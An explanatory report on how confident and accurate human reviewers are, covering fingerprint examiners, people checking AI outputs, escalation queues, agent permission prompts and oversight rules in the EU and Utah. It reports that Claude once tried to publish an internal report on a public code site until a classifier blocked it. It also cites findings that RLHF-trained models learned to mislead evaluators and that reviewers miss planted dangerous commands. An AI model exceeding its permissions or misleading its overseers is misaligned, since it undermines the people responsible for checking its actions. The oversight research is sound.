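If four examiners each had an independent 5% chance of accepting a false match, all four would accept it about once in 160,000 cases. But some prints are much more confusing than others. If a false match is so convincing that each examiner has a 50% chance of accepting it, all four will do so once in 16 cases, even if they work separately. Adding reviewers therefore helps least with the cases that are most likely to mislead them.

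These examiners also knew what their colleagues had concluded. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. He had led the unit since 2001, and in thousands of identifications he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may rarely have felt free to disagree.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence that this had caused the error, partly because Moses reached the same conclusion even though he had no FBI colleagues to please. But Moses knew the FBI's conclusion, so his opinion was not independent of it. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

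### Errors that nobody investigates

Inquiries can't establish how often high stakes lead to confident errors, because correct judgments rarely prompt an inquiry. The FBI, for example, required 100% certainty for every match, so it declared correct and false matches with the same confidence. Looking only at the false matches would make confidence seem like a warning sign even if it were unrelated to accuracy.

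Most mistakes also stay hidden. *Study of faulty fingerprints debunks forensic science 'zero error' claim* (2005) describes work by the criminologist Simon Cole, who found only 22 publicly exposed false matches since 1920 but suggested that as many as a thousand a year could occur in the United States. Mayfield's case came to light because a foreign police force had its own laboratory, doubted the match and found the right man. A false match in an ordinary burglary would seldom get that much attention.

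Famous cases can look more error-prone than they are because their errors are more likely to come to light. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 identifications in famous cases and 9,000 in ordinary ones, and 1% of each are wrong, giving 10 errors in famous cases and 90 in ordinary ones. If half of the errors in famous cases are discovered but only one in 45 of those in ordinary cases, the public will hear of five errors in famous cases and two in ordinary ones. High stakes will seem to cause mistakes, even though the error rate is the same.

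The same difficulty affects the search for causes. Investigators found that the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion, but this was also true of the thousands of other matches the unit verified, most of which were presumably correct. A flaw that is just as common among correct judgments can't explain why this one went wrong. The Inspector General's argument about the seven other prints is stronger than most of the explanations because it compares the error with cases in which the same examiner, under the same pressure, made no error.

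To learn whether famous cases have a higher error rate, the FBI would need to re-examine random samples of matches from famous and ordinary cases, including matches that nobody has questioned. After the Mayfield error, it began reviewing earlier matches made from digital images and any fingerprint evidence against prisoners about to be executed. Those reviews could uncover more mistakes, but neither was designed to compare famous cases with ordinary ones.

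## Studies of people who label and grade AI outputs

Researchers can test how well people check AI outputs by planting mistakes and counting how many get through. In studies of programmers, doctors and members of the public, people missed many of the mistakes and were often just as confident when they judged an output badly as when they judged it well.

Reviewers can be wrongly confident because a case is hard, because the output is persuasive or because the stakes are high. Suppose an AI summarises a drug trial and gets the dose wrong. A researcher could test the effect of difficulty by making the error subtler, and of persuasion by rewriting the same error in a more confident tone. She could test the effect of stakes by leaving the text unchanged and telling only some reviewers that a hospital will use it. Researchers have often varied the difficulty or the wording, but have seldom varied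 the stakes.

### Mistakes in code and in extracted facts

For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to check assertions that an AI had written about short functions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's output breaks a rule. One function, for example, had to list the items that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect assertion for it looked reasonable but rejected the right output whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list.

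Each programmer judged ten assertions, some correct and some not. They recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. These rates give a d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 0.6. Ten developers who thought aloud while doing the task often compared the assertion with the function's description, phrase by phrase. Reviewers who check this way can easily miss a logical error in an assertion that mentions every requirement.

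Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Poor comments lowered the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate ones, which would reduce a 60% chance of being right to 47%. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. So a bad explanation can make people more confident and less accurate when the stakes have not been raised.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw the whole article, some saw the three most relevant passages, and some saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The passages and the explanations both saved time. People with the passages judged about as accurately as people with the whole article, but people with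 the explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors, while remaining highly confident.

The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes pointed out the error instead. A tool built to look for errors might do less harm. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, most participants said the underlying evidence was most useful to them, whether or not the AI's advice was right.

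### Hard questions

People lower their confidence in an AI when they can see that a problem is hard. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 47.8% of participants thought all of the AI's results were correct on simple problems, compared with 36.4% on difficult problems and 4.5% on complex ones. These percentages imply only 22 or 23 participants. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same general pattern over three rounds of a survey, except on one problem where reported confidence was 93.8% and accuracy was 47.8%. Like the internists who missed 94% of the harder diagnoses, these participants seem to have had little sign that anything was wrong.

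People can be more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study. They then showed participants an AI's answer, which was sometimes wrong.

| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with it | 67.2% | 78.2% |
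| Participants who were right | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Average confidence rating | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Average time on the question | 1.05 minutes | 0.89 minutes |

These figures are for answers that came without sources or an explanation, so elaborate arguments can't account for the difference. The paper attributes it to the choice of questions. If most people would get a two-option question wrong on their own, a wrong AI answer will usually match what they already think, so they will accept it quickly. The same AI might not have had this effect if it had made as many mistakes on less misleading questions.

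People can also be easier to persuade when a task is difficult. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people relied too much on the AI, especially when the answers were complex. Checking a summary of a study's main finding takes longer than checking where the study took place, so accepting a ready-made explanation is more tempting.

### Persuasive outputs

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how people grade AI answers that vary in how assertive they sound. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the tone also distorted how they marked errors. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training a model on people's preferences makes it more assertive, which would make its later answers harder to grade. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible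 or relevant.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on human approval changed people's error rates in judging its outputs. Evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct. After the training, the model was no better at question answering or programming, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the question-answering task and 18.3% on the programming task.

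Later experiments compared reading one side of an argument with reading both. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims before and after reading AI arguments. When a single AI argued for one answer, their Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The people who felt surest were badly overconfident. When two AIs argued for opposite answers, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231.

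Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AIs raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that defended one answer barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

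An ordinary AI output resembles the single advocate because it usually presents only one side. But the researchers made that advocate defend the wrong answer as often as the right one. A good assistant is wrong less often, so being persuaded by it should lead to fewer mistakes.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. They let about two thirds of the participants consult a chatbot, and they controlled when it made mistakes so that it was wrong about half the time.

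| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Chatbot available, and right | 71.0% | 77.0% over all questions |
| Chatbot available, and wrong | 31.5% | 77.0% over all questions |

Overall, having the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by about 12, so overconfidence grew from roughly 20 points to 26. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

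Medical studies also show that AI help can make people more or less accurate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists judged cases with and without an AI's help. The help worsened an initially correct judgment in only 32 observations (0.6%), and improvements were more common. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the harm.

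### Raising the stakes

Shaw and Nave tested higher stakes in another experiment, with 450 people. Some could earn 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery with each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. With the chatbot available, they got 63.3% of answers right, compared with 49.6% for people without the rewards and feedback. They also rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the other group. Their confidence was not reliably different and, if anything, was slightly lower. Their overconfidence was about 14 points lower, the opposite of what we would expect if high stakes made people more confident and less accurate.

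The feedback may have caused much of this, because it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback. In their last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every film question. Putting ten cents at stake on each answer still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so the earlier gains can't have come only from people choosing not to consult the AI.

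Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offered much larger sums. They asked 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they showed the freelancers an answer from GPT-4, an older AI model, and the freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The first 67 freelancers earned a flat fee. The other 39 could also earn $15 for every correct answer.

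Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and the bonus didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer, much as Boyle's entrepreneurs interpreted neutral pages as supporting the option they preferred. Freelancers who got no further help from the AI were 74% accurate with or without the bonus. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer got 73% right.

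The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time. They did assign incentives at random in an earlier experiment with 192 people, half of whom knew they could win £6. Knowing about the money did not detectably affect accuracy or calibration. But the prize was for questioning the AI in a way that another AI could usefully imitate, so people had no direct financial reason to answer correctly.

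| Experiment | What raised the stakes | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, 450 people | 20 cents and a lottery ticket per correct answer, plus feedback | Up, 49.6% to 63.3% | No reliable change |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, 853 people, AI answer always shown | Ten cents won or lost per answer | Up, 7% to 14% | Not measured |
| Recchia and colleagues, 192 people | A possible £6 for good questioning | No detectable change | No detectable change in calibration |
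| Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers | $15 per correct answer, not assigned at random | Level at 74% without further AI help | Rose during research, with or without the bonus |
| Johnson, 52 people | A larger bonus and a life-threatening disease | No overall gain, more errors when the AI was wrong | Not measured |

Higher stakes seem to have done harm in only one of these experiments, Johnson's. When people had judged an image correctly on their own and the AI then gave wrong advice, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes. That difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.054).

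Researchers don't appear to have warned some reviewers that an AI output might be dangerous, shown others the same output without the warning, and measured both confidence and accuracy. This includes reviewers responsible for real decisions. The claim that high stakes make people more confident and less accurate is therefore untested for the safety review of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from people answering quizzes for money, and it mostly suggests the opposite.

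Time pressure, which often accompanies a serious case, may reduce accuracy more than high stakes do. In another experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who had the chatbot available, accuracy was 39% with the deadline and 52% without it, though late answers accounted for some of the difference.

### Labellers' confidence as a guide to quality

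Companies that train AI models pay people to label outputs, for instance by marking which of two answers is better. If labellers' confidence reflects their accuracy, a company can keep the confident labels and check the rest.

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that confidence ratings can help to some extent in choosing which judgments to check again. After people had read a debate, 61.3% of their judgments were correct. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 made up 27.6% of the total, and 75.0% of them were correct, which implies that about 56% of the rest were correct. A manager who sent only the rest for a second check would miss about 18% of all the errors. She would also be wrong to take the high ratings literally, since fewer than 85% of those judgments were correct.

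In Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards, a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. For someone with an even chance of being right, that is an increase from 50% to about 55%. Confidence did predict accuracy, but accuracy rose only about half as fast as confidence.

Many labelling tasks have no known right answer, so researchers measure agreement instead. For *PADMÉ* (2026), three people labelled each of 150 pairs and said whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. But people can agree on a mistake. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), raters were slightly more confident when they agreed with the majority (4.18 out of 5) than when they didn't (3.86), but this doesn't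 show whether the majority was right.

When people rely on a misleading cue, their confident answers can be less accurate than their uncertain ones. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts and chose which one a human had written. Those who received no feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, and did worse than chance on those pairs, so keeping only their most confident labels would have made the data worse. Participants who received feedback did far better when they were certain. A company therefore needs to test labellers on some items with known answers before it uses their confidence to decide which labels to trust.

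### Paying people to skip

Another approach lets labellers skip items they are unsure about and pays them in a way that makes skipping worthwhile. *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a scheme that mixes a few known-answer questions in with the others. In its simplest form, a labeller's bonus doubles for each known-answer question they get right, stays the same for each one they skip, and drops to zero if they get any wrong.

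More generally, suppose the company wants answers only from workers whose confidence is above some threshold T. It multiplies the bonus by 1/T for each correct answer. A worker who has a probability p of being right can then expect answering to multiply her bonus by

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping a question leaves a worker's bonus unchanged, while a wrong answer reduces it to zero, so she should answer only when her chance of being right is above a threshold set by the reward for a correct answer. Doubling the bonus sets the threshold at 50%. That would be useless for a choice between "safe" and "dangerous", because a worker who picks the likelier option is always at least 50% sure. With a threshold of 80%, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25. Someone who is 70% sure should then skip, because answering would multiply her expected bonus by only 0.875.

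The scheme rewards people for acting on their confidence, but it cannot make that confidence accurate. A worker who feels 90% sure but has only a 70% chance of being right will answer and lose an eighth of her expected bonus each time. The scheme also treats all mistakes alike, although passing a dangerous output may do far more harm than blocking a harmless one.

An AI's answer can make people much less willing to decline a question. In Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment, people said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions when they had no AI and to 6% when they could consult one. Putting money at stake helped only a little in the experiment where the AI's answer always appeared. People with ten cents at stake declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right and got 79% wrong. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, but would have lost nothing if they had declined them all.

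## What changes when an AI output is escalated to a person

In most of those experiments, the researchers chose which AI answers people saw. In an organisation, a filter or a worried colleague chooses which outputs reach the reviewer. Escalated outputs tend to be harder to judge than routine ones, and more of them are dangerous. The reviewer also knows that somebody was worried and that a mistake would have worse consequences. If her confidence or accuracy differs between routine and escalated cases, any of these changes could be responsible.

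### How each change should affect the reviewer

Harder cases should make the reviewer less accurate. Her confidence should fall too, but by much less, as it did among the internists. Difficulty alone can therefore make her overconfident on escalated cases, though it is unlikely to raise her confidence.

How much harder the cases get depends on how the system picks them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that sorts photographs from wildlife cameras. The AI scores each photograph from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to contain an animal. The system hands a photograph to a person when the score falls in a range where people have tended to do better than the AI, so people get the ambiguous images. A safety filter that escalates every output with a high danger score instead sends people a mix of plainly dangerous outputs and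 harmless ones that look just like them.

A higher base rate of danger doesn't change a reviewer's skill, but if she knows about it, she should call outputs dangerous more readily. She should also be more confident when she calls one dangerous and less confident when she passes one. People are bad at adjusting for base rates, as the Nairobi students were with the cancer problem. Danger is still rare even among flagged outputs, and a reviewer who ignores this will be much too confident when she calls one dangerous.

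Learning that somebody was worried is the change most likely to raise the reviewer's confidence, just as the hint about the lineup raised confidence in the bank robbery experiment. The effect on her accuracy depends on how often such worries are justified and on exactly what she is told about them.

In a study by Bondi and colleagues, each participant judged 80 photographs that an AI had handed over. For each one, they were told that the AI had deferred to them, what it had predicted, both, or neither. People were more accurate when they were told only that the AI had deferred, even though this gave no hint about the answer, perhaps because they looked harder. This supports the usual argument for escalation. The predictions didn't help, since the researchers had picked photographs on which the AI was right only half the time.

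A similar message had a worse side effect in a hospital study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments, on paper, for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. On the diagnoses that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its predictions. Other clinicians saw "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians did without AI.

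Before starting, these clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition. Some may still have taken the lack of a stated result to mean that nothing was wrong. Tiredness could also have contributed, because everyone judged the cases without AI first. A "high risk" label would presumably have the opposite effect and make reviewers more likely to see danger, but the experiment shows that even a neutral handover message can change the kind of mistake people make.

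Organisations count on higher stakes to make reviewers more careful, but the evidence that this happens is weak. Taken together, the experiments with money and the Canadian analysts' forecasts give no reason to expect reviewers to become more confident or less accurate, apart from the extra false alarms that a reviewer accepts when she sensibly lowers her threshold.

### A queue of 575 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter flags 80 of the dangerous ones and 495 (5%) of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives 575 outputs, and 14% of them are dangerous, compared with 1% before filtering. The other 20 dangerous outputs never reach her.

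The table shows what happens if she is right about 80% of the dangerous outputs in her queue and 80% of the harmless ones, and if she is right about only 60% of each.

| | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs she catches | 64 | 48 |
| Dangerous outputs she passes | 16 | 32 |
| Harmless outputs she blocks | 99 | 198 |
| Harmless outputs she passes | 396 | 297 |
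| Share of her "dangerous" verdicts that are right | 39% | 20% |
| Share of her "harmless" verdicts that are right | 96% | 90% |

Suppose the reviewer says she is 90% certain of every verdict. Her employer will expect about 58 mistakes, but she will make 115 if she is right 80% of the time and 230 if she is right 60% of the time.

In most of these mistakes, the reviewer blocked a harmless output. When a reviewer passes an output, 90% certainty is too low for the better reviewer and almost exactly right for the worse one. An organisation that audited only released outputs would therefore conclude that the worse reviewer was perfectly calibrated, and would never find out that four in five of her "dangerous" verdicts were wrong.

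Those verdicts are so unreliable because dangerous outputs are rare. Before filtering, the odds that an output is dangerous are 1 to 99. The filter flags dangerous outputs 16 times as often as harmless ones (80% compared with 5%), which raises the odds to 16 to 99. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time calls dangerous outputs "dangerous" four times as often as harmless ones, so a "dangerous" verdict from her raises the odds to 64 to 99, or a 39% chance that the output is dangerous. To raise that chance to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, she would need to call dangerous outputs "dangerous" about 56 times as often as harmless ones, which means being right about 98% of the time on both kinds.

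If the developers make the AI safer, an even smaller share of the reviewer's "dangerous" verdicts will be right, although she is as skilled as before. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are dangerous. The same filter will flag 8 of them and about 500 harmless ones. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will block about 6 of the dangerous outputs and 100 of the harmless ones, so only 6% of her "dangerous" verdicts will be right.

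These calculations use her accuracy on flagged outputs. If her employer tests her on a random sample, where most harmless outputs look harmless, she might score 80% on the test but 60% on flagged outputs.

### Acting on "90% sure"

Her employer could do without a reviewer and block everything the filter flags. Whether that is better depends on how accurate she is. If releasing a dangerous output does as much harm as blocking 20 harmless ones, and each blocked harmless output counts as one unit of harm, blocking the whole queue does 495 units. If she really were right 90% of the time on both kinds of output, she would pass 8 dangerous ones and block about 50 harmless ones, for a total of about 210 units. At 80% accuracy the total is 419, still less than from blocking everything. At 60% it is 838, so blocking everything would do less harm. An employer who assumes she is as accurate as she says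 she is will still leave the decisions to her.

Her confidence also affects whether anyone else looks at the case. Many organisations would ask for a second opinion when a reviewer is unsure, say less than 85% certain. If she always says 90%, none of the 575 outputs gets a second opinion, and 16 or 32 dangerous ones go out. Similarly, the more confident internists asked for fewer tests. An escalated case has often already been through the automatic checks, so there may be no later chance to catch a confident mistake.

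An underconfident reviewer has the opposite effect. Suppose she is right 80% of the time but never says she is more than 60% sure. Under the same rule, all 575 outputs go to a second person, which takes 96 hours at ten minutes each. If nobody has that time and the organisation blocks whatever she isn't 85% sure is harmless, it stops 16 dangerous outputs but also blocks the 396 harmless ones she had correctly cleared. Blocking about 25 harmless outputs for each dangerous one would make sense if the dangerous ones were nerve agent recipes, but not if they were bad tax advice. Delay can also do harm, for example when the blocked output answers a nurse's question about an overdose.

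### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Some organisations send a person almost everything, not only the worrying cases. AI agents that write and run code often ask for permission before each risky step, and nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* had cited an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

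A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. So Anthropic also ran a test in which researchers replaced one permission request, partway through each session, with a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring.

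Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The commands were meant to be obvious, so difficulty can't easily explain this. People seem to stop looking after a long run of harmless requests. Sending them fewer requests, with a higher share of dangerous ones, might therefore make them more accurate, which is a good argument for filtering requests before they reach the reviewer.

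Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and matter more to the user, so this rate could be a sign that people review more carefully when more is at stake. But many users may reject a plan because they want the program built differently, which has little to do with danger.

Anthropic has since replaced most of these requests with an automatic classifier that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. In August 2026 it made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The permission requests return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier stopped 89% of the planted commands, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't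 show how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked.

The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%). Having a person approve commands in this way after the classifier had passed them would have added almost no protection. But nobody had warned the testers about any particular command, so the result doesn't show how well people judge commands that a filter has flagged.

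Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is reasonable if reviewers check more carefully when they know a lot depends on a command, but the study didn't test whether they do.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. The term describes the whole system, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether a particular output is dangerous.

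The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

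These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

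Article 14 addresses reviewers' excessive trust in the machine but does much less about excessive trust in their own judgment. It sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers and doesn't require anyone to measure how often they are right. In the example above, the reviewer who is right 60% of the time could understand automation bias, have a working stop button and still pass 32 dangerous outputs. The two-person rule comes closer to addressing this problem, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion, as the FBI's verifier did in the Mayfield case.

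Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for dealing with automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide an AI system and the organisations that use it. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, although the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases a reviewer gets and how long she has for each.

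### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah schedules human review by how long the AI has been in use, and only partly by how worrying a case is. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages:

| Stage | What physicians review |
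|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move to the next stage, the AI's prescriptions must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

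In the first two stages, physicians see every case, so their queue has the same base rate of mistakes as the AI's work overall, and no alarm shapes their expectations. The last stage combines escalation with sampling. If the company draws the 10% at random, the sample will show how the AI does on cases that were not escalated.

The targets are less demanding than they sound because the samples are small. An AI that physicians would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. A serious side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 100. If the AI later writes 500 prescriptions a month and one in 100 contains a particular mistake, a random sample of 50 will include that mistake in only about 40% of months.

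The agreement rate could also be high when some of the prescriptions are poor. The two physicians may work independently of each other, but both are approving a prescription the AI has already written, and they may tend to go along with it. Asking them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be a fairer test of accuracy.

Utah had already used a similar schedule for Doctronic, an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state's medical board worried that the AI would authorise refills by itself. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state said it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight.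 The director of the state's AI office told the broadcaster KSL, for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that members of the licensing board then helped develop the acne pilot.

### What a person can add

Human reviewers are most useful when they have information the filter lacks. A command to delete a customer's records looks the same whether the customer asked for it or the agent misunderstood, so a filter can't distinguish the two cases without access to the request. A reviewer who can phone the customer can find out. Anthropic describes an incident of its own in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user, who presumably knew whether outsiders were allowed to see the report.

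A person can also help by making different mistakes from the machine. In the wildlife data that Bondi and colleagues used to design their system, individual volunteers were right about 96.1% of the photographs and the AI about 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right about 99.4%. So volunteers were right about nearly four in five of the photographs that the AI got wrong, whereas the testers caught one in twenty of the commands that Anthropic's classifier missed. The wildlife figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers took the volunteers' consensus as the truth. Bondi and colleagues also cite a study in which child-welfare hotline staff recognised many of the mistakes made by a risk-scoring tool, so people can catch a machine's mistakes in serious work too.

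Some decisions need a person for reasons other than accuracy. Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and its medical adviser told KSL that any other medication goes to the company's clinicians. They have the authority to prescribe it, whether or not they would catch more mistakes than the AI. Someone must also be accountable for harm from a bad decision. In the Utah Department of Commerce's twelve-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state declines to endorse the technology and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its outputs. The company therefore has a strong reason to have physicians check its prescriptions, but its liability doesn't make those physicians more accurate.

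Extra information can make a reviewer more accurate. Suppose the reviewer in the example can look up who asked for each output and why, and that this makes her right 98% of the time. She will catch 78 of the 80 dangerous outputs in her queue and block only 10 harmless ones. About 89% of her "dangerous" verdicts will be right, so when she blocks an output and says she is 90% sure, her employer could safely believe her.

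## Training, feedback and justification for reviewers

Extra information isn't always available, so organisations can also warn reviewers about overconfidence, show them how often they were right, ask them to argue against their own answers or make them explain their verdicts. Several of these methods have reduced overconfidence, which paying people to report their confidence truthfully doesn't reliably do. Fewer have improved accuracy, and researchers have rarely tested any of them on people who believed that a lot depended on the answer.

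### Warnings and lessons

Friedman tested training in his survey of security officials. He randomly assigned 689 officials to read a text before answering, while another 643 went straight to the questions. The text said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. It included a graph of how often those participants had been right at each level of certainty. Officials spent about two minutes reading the text.

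The trained officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. Their average confidence in the answer they thought more likely was about 73%, while the others' was 78%. Friedman estimates that this drop accounts for 91% of the improvement. The text therefore did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones. The trained officials would still have scored better by answering 50% every time.

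A warning like this helps only people who are overconfident. The Canadian intelligence analysts were nearly eight points underconfident. If the same text had made them five points less sure of every forecast, their Brier score would have been about 0.01 worse. An organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers are overconfident before telling them to be less sure. Friedman's officials answered the questions straight after reading the text, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

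In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) tested longer training over a much longer period. In a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, 2,860 people made almost 500,000 forecasts over three years, on questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take an hour of online training or none.

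The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to avoid overconfidence and excessive caution. They also took a practice quiz, rated their confidence in their answers and then learned how accurate they had been.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
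| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training helped the forecasters mainly by lowering their confidence, while working in teams mainly made them more accurate. Both benefits lasted throughout the tournament, even though the training took only an hour. But the forecasters were not very overconfident to begin with, so there was much less to correct than among Friedman's officials.

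The training did not correct overconfidence in the most extreme forecasts. When forecasters were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time, but when they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time. All four groups showed this drop in accuracy near complete certainty. A manager therefore has reason to be wary of treating "100% sure" as stronger evidence than "95% sure", even from a reviewer who has taken a course.

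Practice did not make much difference either. All the forecasters regularly saw their Brier scores, but those with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. People who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate.

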